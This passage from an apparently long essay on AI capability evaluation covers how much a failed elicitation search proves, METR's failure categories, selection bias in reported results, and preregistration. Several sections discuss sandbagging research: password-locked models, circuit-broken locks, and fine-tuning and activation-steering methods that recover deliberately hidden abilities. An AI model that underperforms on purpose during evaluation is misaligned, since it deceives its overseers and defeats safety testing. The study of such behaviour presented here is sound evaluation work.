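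Formulating the problem may be the largest human contribution to a search and the one people are least likely to record. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tried improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, every method, including plain independent sampling, reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, an improvement roughly 20 times as large.

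A single open problem has no held-out version, so a tester who wants to rule out hints tailored to it has to freeze the whole method and run it on new problems. METR does something similar when it tunes its scaffolds on one set of tasks and tests them on another. Gideoni and colleagues ran such a test on scaffolds that search methods had designed for answering AIME questions and chosen by their average score over three evaluations. On held-out questions, the chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell sharply, and all of them did worse than a simple majority vote that a person had designed. Their scores also fell when the researchers evaluated them ten times on the original questions, so the searches had partly been selecting lucky runs.

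## Checking that the method would have found the ability

A failed search is evidence of inability only to the extent that the search would probably have succeeded if the model had the ability. For example, if a bug in the scaffold cuts off half the instructions, the model could fail a thousand times even if it is able to perform the task.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases a general account of evidence on this idea. In *Severe Testing* (2026), she counts data as evidence for a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would very probably have done worse in the test if it were false. In her example, someone sees one white swan and compares two hypotheses, that all swans are black and that 90% of them are white. The swan refutes the first hypothesis but barely tests the second, because it doesn't rule out that only 30% are white. Similarly, 50 failures in a row practically rule out a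 success probability of one half, but they are a poor test of the claim that the probability is below 1%.

### What a failed search is worth

Bayes' rule turns this into a number. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let s be the chance that the method finds an ability that is present. If the method never reports an ability that is absent, the probability that the model has the ability after a failed search is

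π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π).

If the model was equally likely to have or lack the ability before testing, and the method finds a present ability 80% of the time, the probability that the model has the ability despite a negative result is 0.1/0.6, or 17%. The table gives other cases.

| Chance that the method finds a present ability | Ability 10% likely before the test | 50% likely | 90% likely |
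|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

If a careless search fails to find the ability, the odds that the model has it hardly change. Even if a fairly good search fails, the model probably still has the ability if that was very likely beforehand, for example because a slightly weaker model has it.

Getting s up to 80% is hard because three things have to go right. The method has to use a prompt and scaffold that let the model do the task, draw enough samples to include a success, and have a verifier that accepts it. If each of these has a 93% chance of going right, all three go right 80% of the time. Drawing more samples improves only one of them. Repeating the whole search may not help, because a search that failed due to the wrong kind of prompt will fail again for the same reason. Two searches with an 80% chance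 each would leave a 4% chance that the model has the ability only if they missed independently.

Mayo wouldn't endorse this calculation as a measure of how well someone has tested a claim, because she distinguishes that from how probable the claim is. She also generally assigns no prior probabilities. On her account, the evaluator should report the 80% and leave out the 17%. The two approaches differ on whether to use a prior, but both need s.

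### METR's three kinds of failure

One way to raise s is to look at why the model failed and correct the causes that are easy to fix. METR described a procedure for this in its 2024 guidelines. It wanted a score that represents what a model could do with moderate further elicitation, without making the evaluator do all of that work first.

The evaluator starts with basic elicitation. This means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it a scaffold that lets it reason, run commands and manage long tasks. The evaluator then runs the model on development tasks and sorts the failures into three kinds.

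| Kind of failure | Example | On development tasks | On held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to fix it | Count it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it without overfitting to these tasks | Count it as a failure, unless the evaluator chose to treat it as spurious |

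A failure is spurious if a small fix would work on practically all tasks. For failures that come from the model's habits, METR adds that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct them, and that they should recur in the same direction. For example, a failure is spurious if it comes from a habit of always assuming tasks are easier than they are, but misjudging how many tokens an approach will take, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, is a real weakness.

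The evaluator keeps fixing failures on the development tasks until no spurious ones remain and they have worked on every major type. If new types keep appearing, the evaluator may stop after working on the five biggest causes. The evaluator then runs the finished method on the held-out tasks, where they may still fix spurious failures but may not improve the method to address real ones.

Counting a refusal as a success would be wrong in a test of whether a product is useful. Evaluators also retest failures more readily than successes. They may alter and rerun a task with a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task find it easier than before. Retesting failures more readily inflated Scott Alexander's comparison of the two versions of GPT-3. METR accepts this bias because it wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, and a claim of inability is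 stronger if it holds even with generous scoring.

METR lists several warning signs:

- The model often fails easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
- It sometimes succeeds at very hard tasks, which suggests lucky guesses.
- Its scores on one task vary wildly, for example 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.
- It does much better on the development tasks than on the held-out ones, which suggests that the method fits only the former.
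- The total score drops after the evaluator removes or reruns some runs, which suggests that the evaluator is gaming the test.

At the end, the evaluator reads every held-out run that fell short of the best score and explains why it did. The evaluator also declares that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance, and that any safety margin is large enough. METR doesn't ask them to rule out the possibility that a team trying 100 strategies would find one that works, because hardly anyone could. The declaration therefore covers only known methods, not every method in E as an inability claim does. METR suggests checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to do better, which would be much more convincing than the declaration alone.

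METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether failures fall into these three kinds.

### What evaluators do now

The UK government's AI Security Institute has a checklist for the same purpose. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the institute's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep training data separate from test data, and report both the methods that worked and those that didn't. They also look for egregious failures and check that the model is using its tools properly. The institute considers the norms for more creative parts, such as writing good prompts, to be still developing.

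The institute also varies the elicitation to match the people it is worried about, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. These differences correspond to E and B in the full form of an inability claim. An evaluator can then say that the model failed with methods an amateur could use, while leaving open what a well-funded laboratory could do.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests judging whether such a search is good enough by comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people, and more skilled ones, than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, but it doesn't match everyone who works on openly available models. If outsiders later publish better methods, the developer has to run the tests again.

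*Best Practice* (July 2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It warns that poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, and that overfitting can also distort the estimate. It advises evaluators who refine a prompt over several runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. It calls for the same scoring for every model, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

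A paper can report how researchers elicited a model's abilities and still understate what the model can do, because of a weak prompt, unsuitable sampling settings or a poor choice of model to mark the answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which audited academic papers for this reporting, acknowledges that its check can miss these problems. Reading the runs catches more of them, but there can be thousands of runs. The AI Security Institute has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to examine and check their interpretation against the transcript.

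### How much elicitation changes the score

A failure without good elicitation is weaker evidence that a model cannot do a task the more its score could rise with better elicitation. In 2024, METR measured such gains with agents built on GPT-4, using 195 tasks such as repairing a server, answering hard science questions and copying a simple web game. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to predict text completed 5% of them. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30% with the same basic scaffold. METR gives the gain as 26 percentage points, roughly as much as switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

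METR then spent considerable effort improving the agent. It added tools, adjusted the prompts, and trained another model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the real gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model, so an evaluator who uses a ready-made agent can easily get worse performance without knowing it.

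The 26 points may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR also chose some groups of tasks partly because a similar agent could do at least one task in each, which would make differences between agents look larger. But METR couldn't fully retrain GPT-4, so its own additions might have achieved more with better access.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work, though it expected that there was still substantial room for improvement. Some later gains have been larger than eight points. In 2025, Pourcel and colleagues used search to raise each open model's score on ARC-AGI by more than ten points, and in 2026 OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 25 points by changing two settings. The tasks and budgets differ too much to say that elicitation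 matters more now than in 2024. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already a fully trained product, so a simple change can still make a large difference after competent training by the developer.

The AI Security Institute cites research estimating that elicitation improves performance about as much as using five to twenty times the computation in training. If that is right, a test with poor elicitation measures something closer to the ability of an earlier model trained with much less computation.

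### Testing the method on a hidden ability

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a positive control, which is a sample known to contain the virus. If the test misses the virus in that sample, the laboratory can't trust its other negative results. Evaluators can use positive controls too. The simplest is to run a known correct solution through the verifier, which would have exposed some of the broken tests in SWE-bench Verified. Another is to run the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are well known, as METR recommends.

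These controls don't show whether the method would find an ability that a model has but doesn't normally display. To check this, researchers train password-locked models, which do a task well only when the prompt contains a certain password. *Password-locked models*, a post from Redwood Research, says they are useful for studying how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying" and how well an organisation could hide what its model can do. A tester tries to bring out the ability without the password. The model's score with the password measures the ability the tester was trying to find.

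In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to prompts that lacked the password.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Result of fine-tuning on good answers |
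|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Close to full ability, with very few examples |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia-1B | Close to full ability, with very few examples |
| Explaining bugs in programs | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Well short of full ability, however many examples |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Close to full ability, with a few hundred examples |

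For the three tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the ability, and 512 examples weren't much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took more examples, probably because each answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise. The model fell short on explaining bugs, probably because it couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. When the researchers trained it on samples from the strong model it had originally copied, it came very close to full ability on that task too.

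The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, made the locked models better than Llama 7B, but they often remained far worse than they were with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. Their result weakens any conclusion that Claude 3 lacked those abilities.

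They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers. It recovered most of the ability to program and explain bugs, but much less of the ability to do mathematics. Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it hardly ever produces a correct answer, so the training had very few correct answers to reinforce.

#### Harder locks

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made the ability harder to reach. In *The Elicitation Game*, they used ordinary password-locked models and a new kind trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is absent. They tested the models on short programming problems and multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge.

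On the multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques such as showing the model worked examples or writing the start of its answer brought out the ability in both kinds of model. Combining techniques helped. On the programming problems, only further training worked on the circuit-broken models. Activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has enough access to do it.

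The failure of activation steering was itself a claim that a class of methods can't do something, and it lasted about as long as such claims usually do. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's hidden states with and without the password and took the average difference as a direction, v. Earlier attempts had added a fixed amount along such a direction. Le and colleagues instead replaced the hidden state's component along v with t*, the value it has when the password is present:

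h → h − (h·v)v + t*v.

They did this in a few well-chosen layers. In one model where they varied how far the component moved, accuracy stayed low until it had moved about 60% of the way to t*, and then rose sharply. A tester who tried only a smaller shift would have seen almost no effect and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, as much as fine-tuning did. On three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It didn't work on circuit-broken models, and it was fragile on programming tasks in the one general-purpose reasoning model that Le and colleagues tried.

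The method needs a few runs in which the model shows the ability. Le and colleagues could get these because they had the password. An evaluator who doesn't know what brings the ability out has no such runs for the task in question. Runs on a different task may be enough, since a direction that Le and colleagues found with school science questions also unlocked the dangerous knowledge. But the directions for different kinds of lock had little in common, so an evaluator can't assume that a direction found for one kind will work on a lock of an unknown kind.

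#### How much do these controls prove?

Suppose a method finds the ability in all eleven control models. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the method has at least a 76% chance of finding the ability when it is present. If a new model was as likely as not to have the ability before the test, and the method doesn't find it, there is still up to a 19% chance that the model has it. To bring this down to 5%, the method would need to find the ability in every one of about 56 controls.

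This also assumes that the new model is like the controls, which is doubtful. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why an ability might be harder to find in an ordinary model. A locked model may follow a simple rule about the password, whereas an ordinary model's performance can depend on the context in complicated ways. They also trained the locked models specifically to do the task well with the password, which probably made the ability easier to find. And reinforcement learning may work less well on an ordinary model that never produces a partly successful attempt.

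To test whether adding the lock late mattered, they trained small models from scratch on sequences of simple functions, with the lock present from the beginning. These models still unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models that had acquired the lock later.

Password-locked models also represent only one way a test can miss an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 because the harness kept discarding its reasoning. Evaluators could still have made this mistake with a method that unlocked every password-locked model, so they need controls for the scaffold as well as for withheld abilities.

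### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning is still the baseline that other methods are compared against. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted approach and a strong one. Its drawback is that a model that succeeds after fine-tuning may have learned the task from the training examples. Researchers can use the password to confirm that a password-locked model already had the ability, but with an ordinary model they have to infer this from how much training the improvement took and how widely it generalized.

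If a model needs only a few training examples to perform the task, that is good evidence that it already had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked model on four programs, which can't contain the solutions to the roughly 770 other problems they tested it on. The result is harder to interpret when a model needs many examples. The MMLU model needed a few hundred to recover an ability it certainly had, so a rule that using more than 100 examples counts as teaching would have been wrong here.

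Testing on other tasks better shows whether training unlocked an existing ability or taught a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the MMLU model on questions from one group of subjects and found that its score usually recovered on the others too, even when each group had its own password. Questions about one subject don't contain the facts a model needs for another, so it must already have known most of them. Training on programming problems also helped unlock mathematics, and vice versa. If training improves performance only on the exact kind of problem in the examples, it more likely taught the model the ability.

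Some skills are so easy to learn that training a model on them directly can't show whether it already had them. Redwood Research gives the example of misbehaving only when the model sees the date 2024, which even GPT-2 could probably learn to do. Evaluators can avoid this problem by training on one set of tasks and testing on a different one. But the more the two sets differ, the more likely the training is to miss an ability the model has. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a locked model on a kind of problem they had never locked did little to unlock the others. An evaluator who trains a model only on harmless tasks that it already does well may therefore learn little about its ability to do dangerous ones.

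A further check would be to give the same examples to a weaker model known to lack the ability. If it improves just as much, both models are probably learning the ability from the examples. Similarly, running a search with a weaker model helps show what the search contributes.

The distinction matters when the claim is about what people can do with the model as it stands, or when an evaluator wants to know whether others could get the same result without the examples. It doesn't matter if E includes the fine-tuning.

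### The checkable-tasks hypothesis

A model might also underperform deliberately. Joe Carlsmith's *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023) proposes that training can usually overcome both deliberate and unintended underperformance. The hypothesis says that, with rare exceptions, if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done the task, then they can get it to do the task with existing training techniques. If this is true, a serious attempt to train a model on a checkable task should nearly always bring out any ability it has, and a failure would be strong evidence of inability.

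Carlsmith borrows an example in which a blue banana can appear on a computer's screen only if someone has hacked the computer. The evaluator doesn't know how to hack it but can easily see whether the banana appears. A capable model already has the knowledge it needs, which supports the hypothesis. Each time the banana appears, training can make whatever the model did more likely.

The first successful attempt can be hard to get. If the model only fails and the evaluator doesn't know what success looks like, the evaluator has nothing to reinforce or demonstrate. Carlsmith therefore also states a weaker hypothesis, which covers only tasks that people can already do. He was unsure whether the stronger hypothesis, which isn't limited to those tasks, is true.

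The results from password-locked models support the weaker hypothesis fairly well, since good demonstrations nearly always unlocked the models. They support the stronger one only partly, because reinforcement learning worked less well on mathematics. This is a problem for safety testing because the abilities evaluators most want to rule out include some that no human yet has, so nobody can write demonstrations of them.

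Readers of Carlsmith's post objected that the hypothesis is true by definition if a model counts as capable of a task only when a little fine-tuning gets it to do the task. One proposed repair would allow an experiment to refute the hypothesis. It calls a model capable if about 1,000 good demonstrations would be enough to get it to do the task, even if nobody has them. The evaluator can then spend far more, perhaps 1% of the cost of the original training, on getting the model to do the task without them.

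They also objected that cheap attempts at elicitation often fail for ordinary reasons. One person may think of a better prompt than another. A team that spends $1,000 on fine-tuning might get a 50% success rate. Another team might get 95% by spending $1 million, or by spending $1,000 on better-chosen examples. Redwood Research likewise worries more about "boring failures" than about models that strategically resist training. Fine-tuning may need more examples than the evaluator has, or human demonstrations may teach the model a method that doesn't suit it. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people might have lowered their performance.

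A large budget for each ability would deal with many of these failures, but evaluators seldom have one. Spending 1% of the training cost on each of 1,000 abilities would cost ten times as much as training the model. A cheaper plan is to try hard to elicit ten abilities chosen at random and hope that the model then performs as well as it can on the others. That could work if a single cause, such as a general tendency to refuse, was suppressing all the abilities, but it wouldn't fix a bad prompt or a missing tool on the other 990.

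## Reporting when there were many outcomes to choose from

Someone who runs a test many times has to decide which results to publish. An enthusiast who gets a single good output from twenty prompts will probably post it, and a critic who gets nineteen good outputs and an absurd one may post the absurd one. Both outputs are genuine, but a reader can't learn from either how often the model succeeds. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes AI's record in his field as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Choosing among scaffolds, models and sets of tasks can distort the result in the same way.

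### The best of twenty equal scaffolds

Suppose that an evaluator tries 20 scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, and that every scaffold has a 50% chance of solving each task. The average score is 25, with a standard deviation of √(50 × ½ × ½), or about 3.5 tasks, which is 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

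expected best score ≈ 50% + 1.87 × 7.1% ≈ 63%.

An evaluator who reports only the best of the 20 runs therefore overstates their common success rate by about 13 points, while a critic who reports only the worst gets about 37%.

Suppose the claim is that none of these scaffolds has a success rate of 60% or more. The claim is true, but the best observed score will be at least 60% in 88% of such experiments. A significance test doesn't fix this if it ignores that the best score was selected. Many researchers would accept 32 or more solved tasks as evidence that a scaffold's success rate is above 50%, because a single scaffold of this quality solves that many only 3.2% of the time. But the best of 20 does so 48% of the time.

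The evaluator can fix this by running the winning scaffold once on 50 new tasks. Its earlier luck doesn't affect the new score, which is 50% on average and reaches 60% only about 10% of the time. The evaluator has to accept that score, because trying the second-best scaffold on the same new tasks would start the selection again.

The table shows about how many percentage points the best score adds when every scaffold's true rate is 50%.

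| Scaffolds tried | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 20 | 13 | 4 |
| 100 | 18 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 7 |

These figures are close to the worst case, because real scaffolds tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If all 20 scaffolds always solved the same half of the tasks and never solved the other half, every scaffold would score 25, and none could score higher by luck.

Choosing among outcomes is fine when the user can do it too, as long as the report labels the figure as pass@k and not as the success rate of one attempt. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares a model that picks the best of several solutions to a group of students who work separately and submit only their best answer. Epoch AI reported both figures separately when it ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The model solved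 six of the 48 problems in each run (13%) and eight across both (17% for pass@2).

### Can anyone refute a claim of discovery?

Critics often accuse people who make inability claims of moving the goalposts. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, makes a similar complaint about the other side, and argues that claims that language models can do new science fail Popper's test because nobody outside the team can check them. He gives several reasons:

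- Outsiders can't search the training data, so they can't tell whether a "new" result was already there, perhaps in another language.
- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment.
- Without the full transcripts, nobody knows how much of the discovery the scientists supplied in their prompts.
- Teams seldom publish failed attempts, or estimate what the same researchers would have achieved with the same resources and no AI.

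Mossel applies this to the 2025 AlphaEvolve paper, which Tao co-wrote. He praises it for working through a fixed collection of 67 research problems in limited time. But it didn't report the full history of prompts and failures, or the total computation. Several researchers also worked at once, so one person's insight could have reached another's prompts. Tao seems to share much of the concern. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he says that most public evidence about AI and research mathematics doesn't come from controlled conditions, and that the number of attempts, the human help and the computation often aren't disclosed.

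Even the organisers of an official competition may be unable to check how AI companies got their results. When AI companies announced their results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, its president said the organisation couldn't validate how much computation they had used or whether people had helped, according to The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter.

Still, Mossel's own examples show that outsiders can refute some of these claims. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME was said to have discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. Materials scientists later showed, without needing the training data, that many were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. Anyone who finds an older publication can refute the claim that a result is new. But outsiders can't check whether the model found the result without help, because only the team has the records.

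Mossel proposes that a team must publish four things before its AI discovery counts as scientifically valid: the training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model's architecture and weights, and the transcript of prompts and responses that led to the discovery. The leading companies don't publish the first three for their best models, so none of those models' discoveries would qualify, even one with a machine-checked proof. This standard is too strict for judging whether the mathematics is correct, which depends only on the proof, but it is reasonable for judging a claim about how the model reached the result.

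The four items do not require a team to report its failures. A team that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts could meet every requirement by publishing the transcript of the success, without mentioning the other 9,999. The items also do not require a team to report the computation it used, although Mossel criticises the AlphaEvolve paper for leaving this out.

For inability claims, the list needs more changes. The tester's evidence consists of failures, so the tester has to publish those instead of the transcript of a discovery. The weights are the most useful item, because a sceptic needs the exact model to try a method that the tester missed. The training data matters mainly when someone offers a success as a refutation, since the model may have copied the answer. It matters much less for failures, because failing when the answer was in the training data makes the case for inability, if anything,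 stronger. Nobody should publish the weights to support a claim that a model can't help build a weapon, because if the claim were false, the published model could help people build it. An outside evaluator with private access has to check that claim instead.

### Sixty-eight problems with a denominator

Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions to open problems as "a numerator without a denominator". Their FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, supplies the denominator with a set of 68 conjectures. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, and from the 652 still open he chose the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. It gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to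 $300 and 72 hours.

Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and the others resolved none. Astra also disproved a third, but the software had calculated the cost at an older model's rates because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's. At Astra's actual rates, which were about twice as high, the disproof cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it. This lowered the score from 4% to 3%. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because the software had overstated Astra's remaining budget during the test, and Astra might have paced its work differently with the correct figure.

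Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists these separately and states that they are not a benchmark score. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra resolved five conjectures.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
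| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. A press release that gave only the last column of the table would have implied that a solution costs a few hundred dollars.

Epoch also reported 172 completed attempts that failed, spread over 56 of the unsolved conjectures with between two and five on each. By the 3/n rule, the average success rate across those attempts was probably below 2%. But so few failures are weak evidence about any single conjecture, since a model with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. Some failures may also have come from having to write the proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem,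 the written proof took 18 pages, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. So the failures support the claim that Astra couldn't prove most of these conjectures in Lean for $300 each, but they are weaker evidence that it couldn't find the arguments.

Separate reporting became more useful in the following weeks. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark marks each solution as coming from the benchmark run, from Epoch's other attempts or from outside, and only solutions from the benchmark run count towards a score. Readers can therefore see that AI has solved more of the problems without concluding that Astra would now do better with $300.

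First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, controls the test in another way. It uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and sent 39 solutions to expert referees, who didn't know which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade. That figure combines the results of all four systems, so a user with access to only one should expect less.

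### A bet on five pictures

Selection can also be part of the agreed terms. In June 2022, OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected such problems to disappear with a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor thought that truly solving them would take something close to general intelligence, and the two bet $100 on it.

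*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten images for each. The prompts described:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, whose shoulder carries a raven holding a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
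- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image in ten was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

These terms were generous, since a model that drew only about one image in fifteen correctly would win half the time. Its chance of passing a given prompt, pass@10, would be one half, which gives it an even chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. But the limit of ten images still made the bet a meaningful test. A model that got one image in 50 right would win only about 5% of the time, and one that got one in five right would win about 99% of the time. The choice of model helped Alexander somewhat, because if four models each got one image in 50 right, at least one of them would win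 about 17% of the time.

#### Three months later

In September 2022, Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had tested four models, and he gave Google's Imagen three out of five. Another Google model, Parti, got two. He didn't count its third success because it came in the eleventh image. Imagen wasn't allowed to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He accepted one robot as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer" because it wore a little hat.

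Many of his readers objected. Surge AI, a company that hires people to rate AI outputs, asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split five to five on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge had also shown workers the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the guesses it published, nobody put the bell on the llama's tail or mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. This is a good check because people who know what a picture should contain are more likely to see it there. Surge concluded that the bet should continue, and Alexander agreed to wait.

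| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, later cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Edwin Chen of Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

The result depended almost as much on the judge as on the model. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked forecasters whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. They put the chance at 90%, but none did. A forum post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, gave Imagen 3 four out of five, one more than Alexander gave it, based on only four images per prompt. The argument ended in June 2025, when GPT-4o got every scene right on the first try, although Gwern accepted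 the basketball as red only after allowing for a yellow tint.

Soon after making the bet, Vitor noticed that counting only the best image made the AI's job too easy. He said in a comment under a post by Marcus that he wouldn't pull out because of this, and that even a sloppy bet makes it harder to change the criteria afterwards. He was right about that. The terms let Alexander choose among ten images and several models, but they also fixed the prompts, the number of images, the date and the judge. Alexander could still lose, and in 2022 he effectively did. Most of the trouble came from the terms being vague about what counts as a correct picture.

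#### The critic's selection

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that image models had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained its model on them. Marcus then tried new prompts on GPT-4o. The model failed four times in a row on a request for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour.

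That refutes the claim that GPT-4o can draw any scene a person can describe, and Alexander had already published an example of it failing. But these examples don't show how often GPT-4o fails. A model that drew 80% of such scenes correctly would produce six failures in about 30 prompts. Marcus reports one success, a scientist holding a frisbee with a basketball on top, but doesn't say how many prompts he tried. He also predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. To make this prediction as testable as the bet, he would need to specify how many prompts a critic may try and who judges the pictures.

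### Registering the plan

Researchers in medicine and psychology often limit selective reporting by pre-registration, which means putting a time-stamped plan in a repository before they collect data. Carro, Burnell and colleagues adapt this to AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*. Their protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register the first three before collecting the main data. They may change the plan later, but the final report must describe and explain every change.

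Carro and colleagues argue that the protocol does not take too much work, because evaluators would have to do most of that work later anyway. The protocol also allows exploration, as long as the report labels it. They concede that it does not suit very urgent or purely exploratory evaluations. They worked through six examples, five of them based on existing studies. The examples show that the protocol can describe different kinds of evaluation, but not that following it makes results more accurate.

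An adaptive search for a model's abilities is hard to preregister in detail, because evaluators choose each prompt after seeing how the earlier ones failed. They can still preregister the budget, the stopping point, the judge, and the held-out tasks on which they will run the finished method once.

Registration also depends on trust, since an evaluator could run the test first and register it afterwards. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers, gives a registration date earlier than its publication as a preprint, but that doesn't by itself prove that the plan came before the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering a plan for models that hadn't been released yet, so nobody could have tested them in advance. In March 2026 the researchers registered their data, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and a definition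 of which future models would qualify. They then waited for companies to release new models and ran the plan on all six that qualified. This works well for comparing models under fixed conditions, but it is less suited to testing an inability claim, because settings chosen on old models may not suit a new one and could make it look less capable.

Whether or not the evaluators registered a plan, their report should state:

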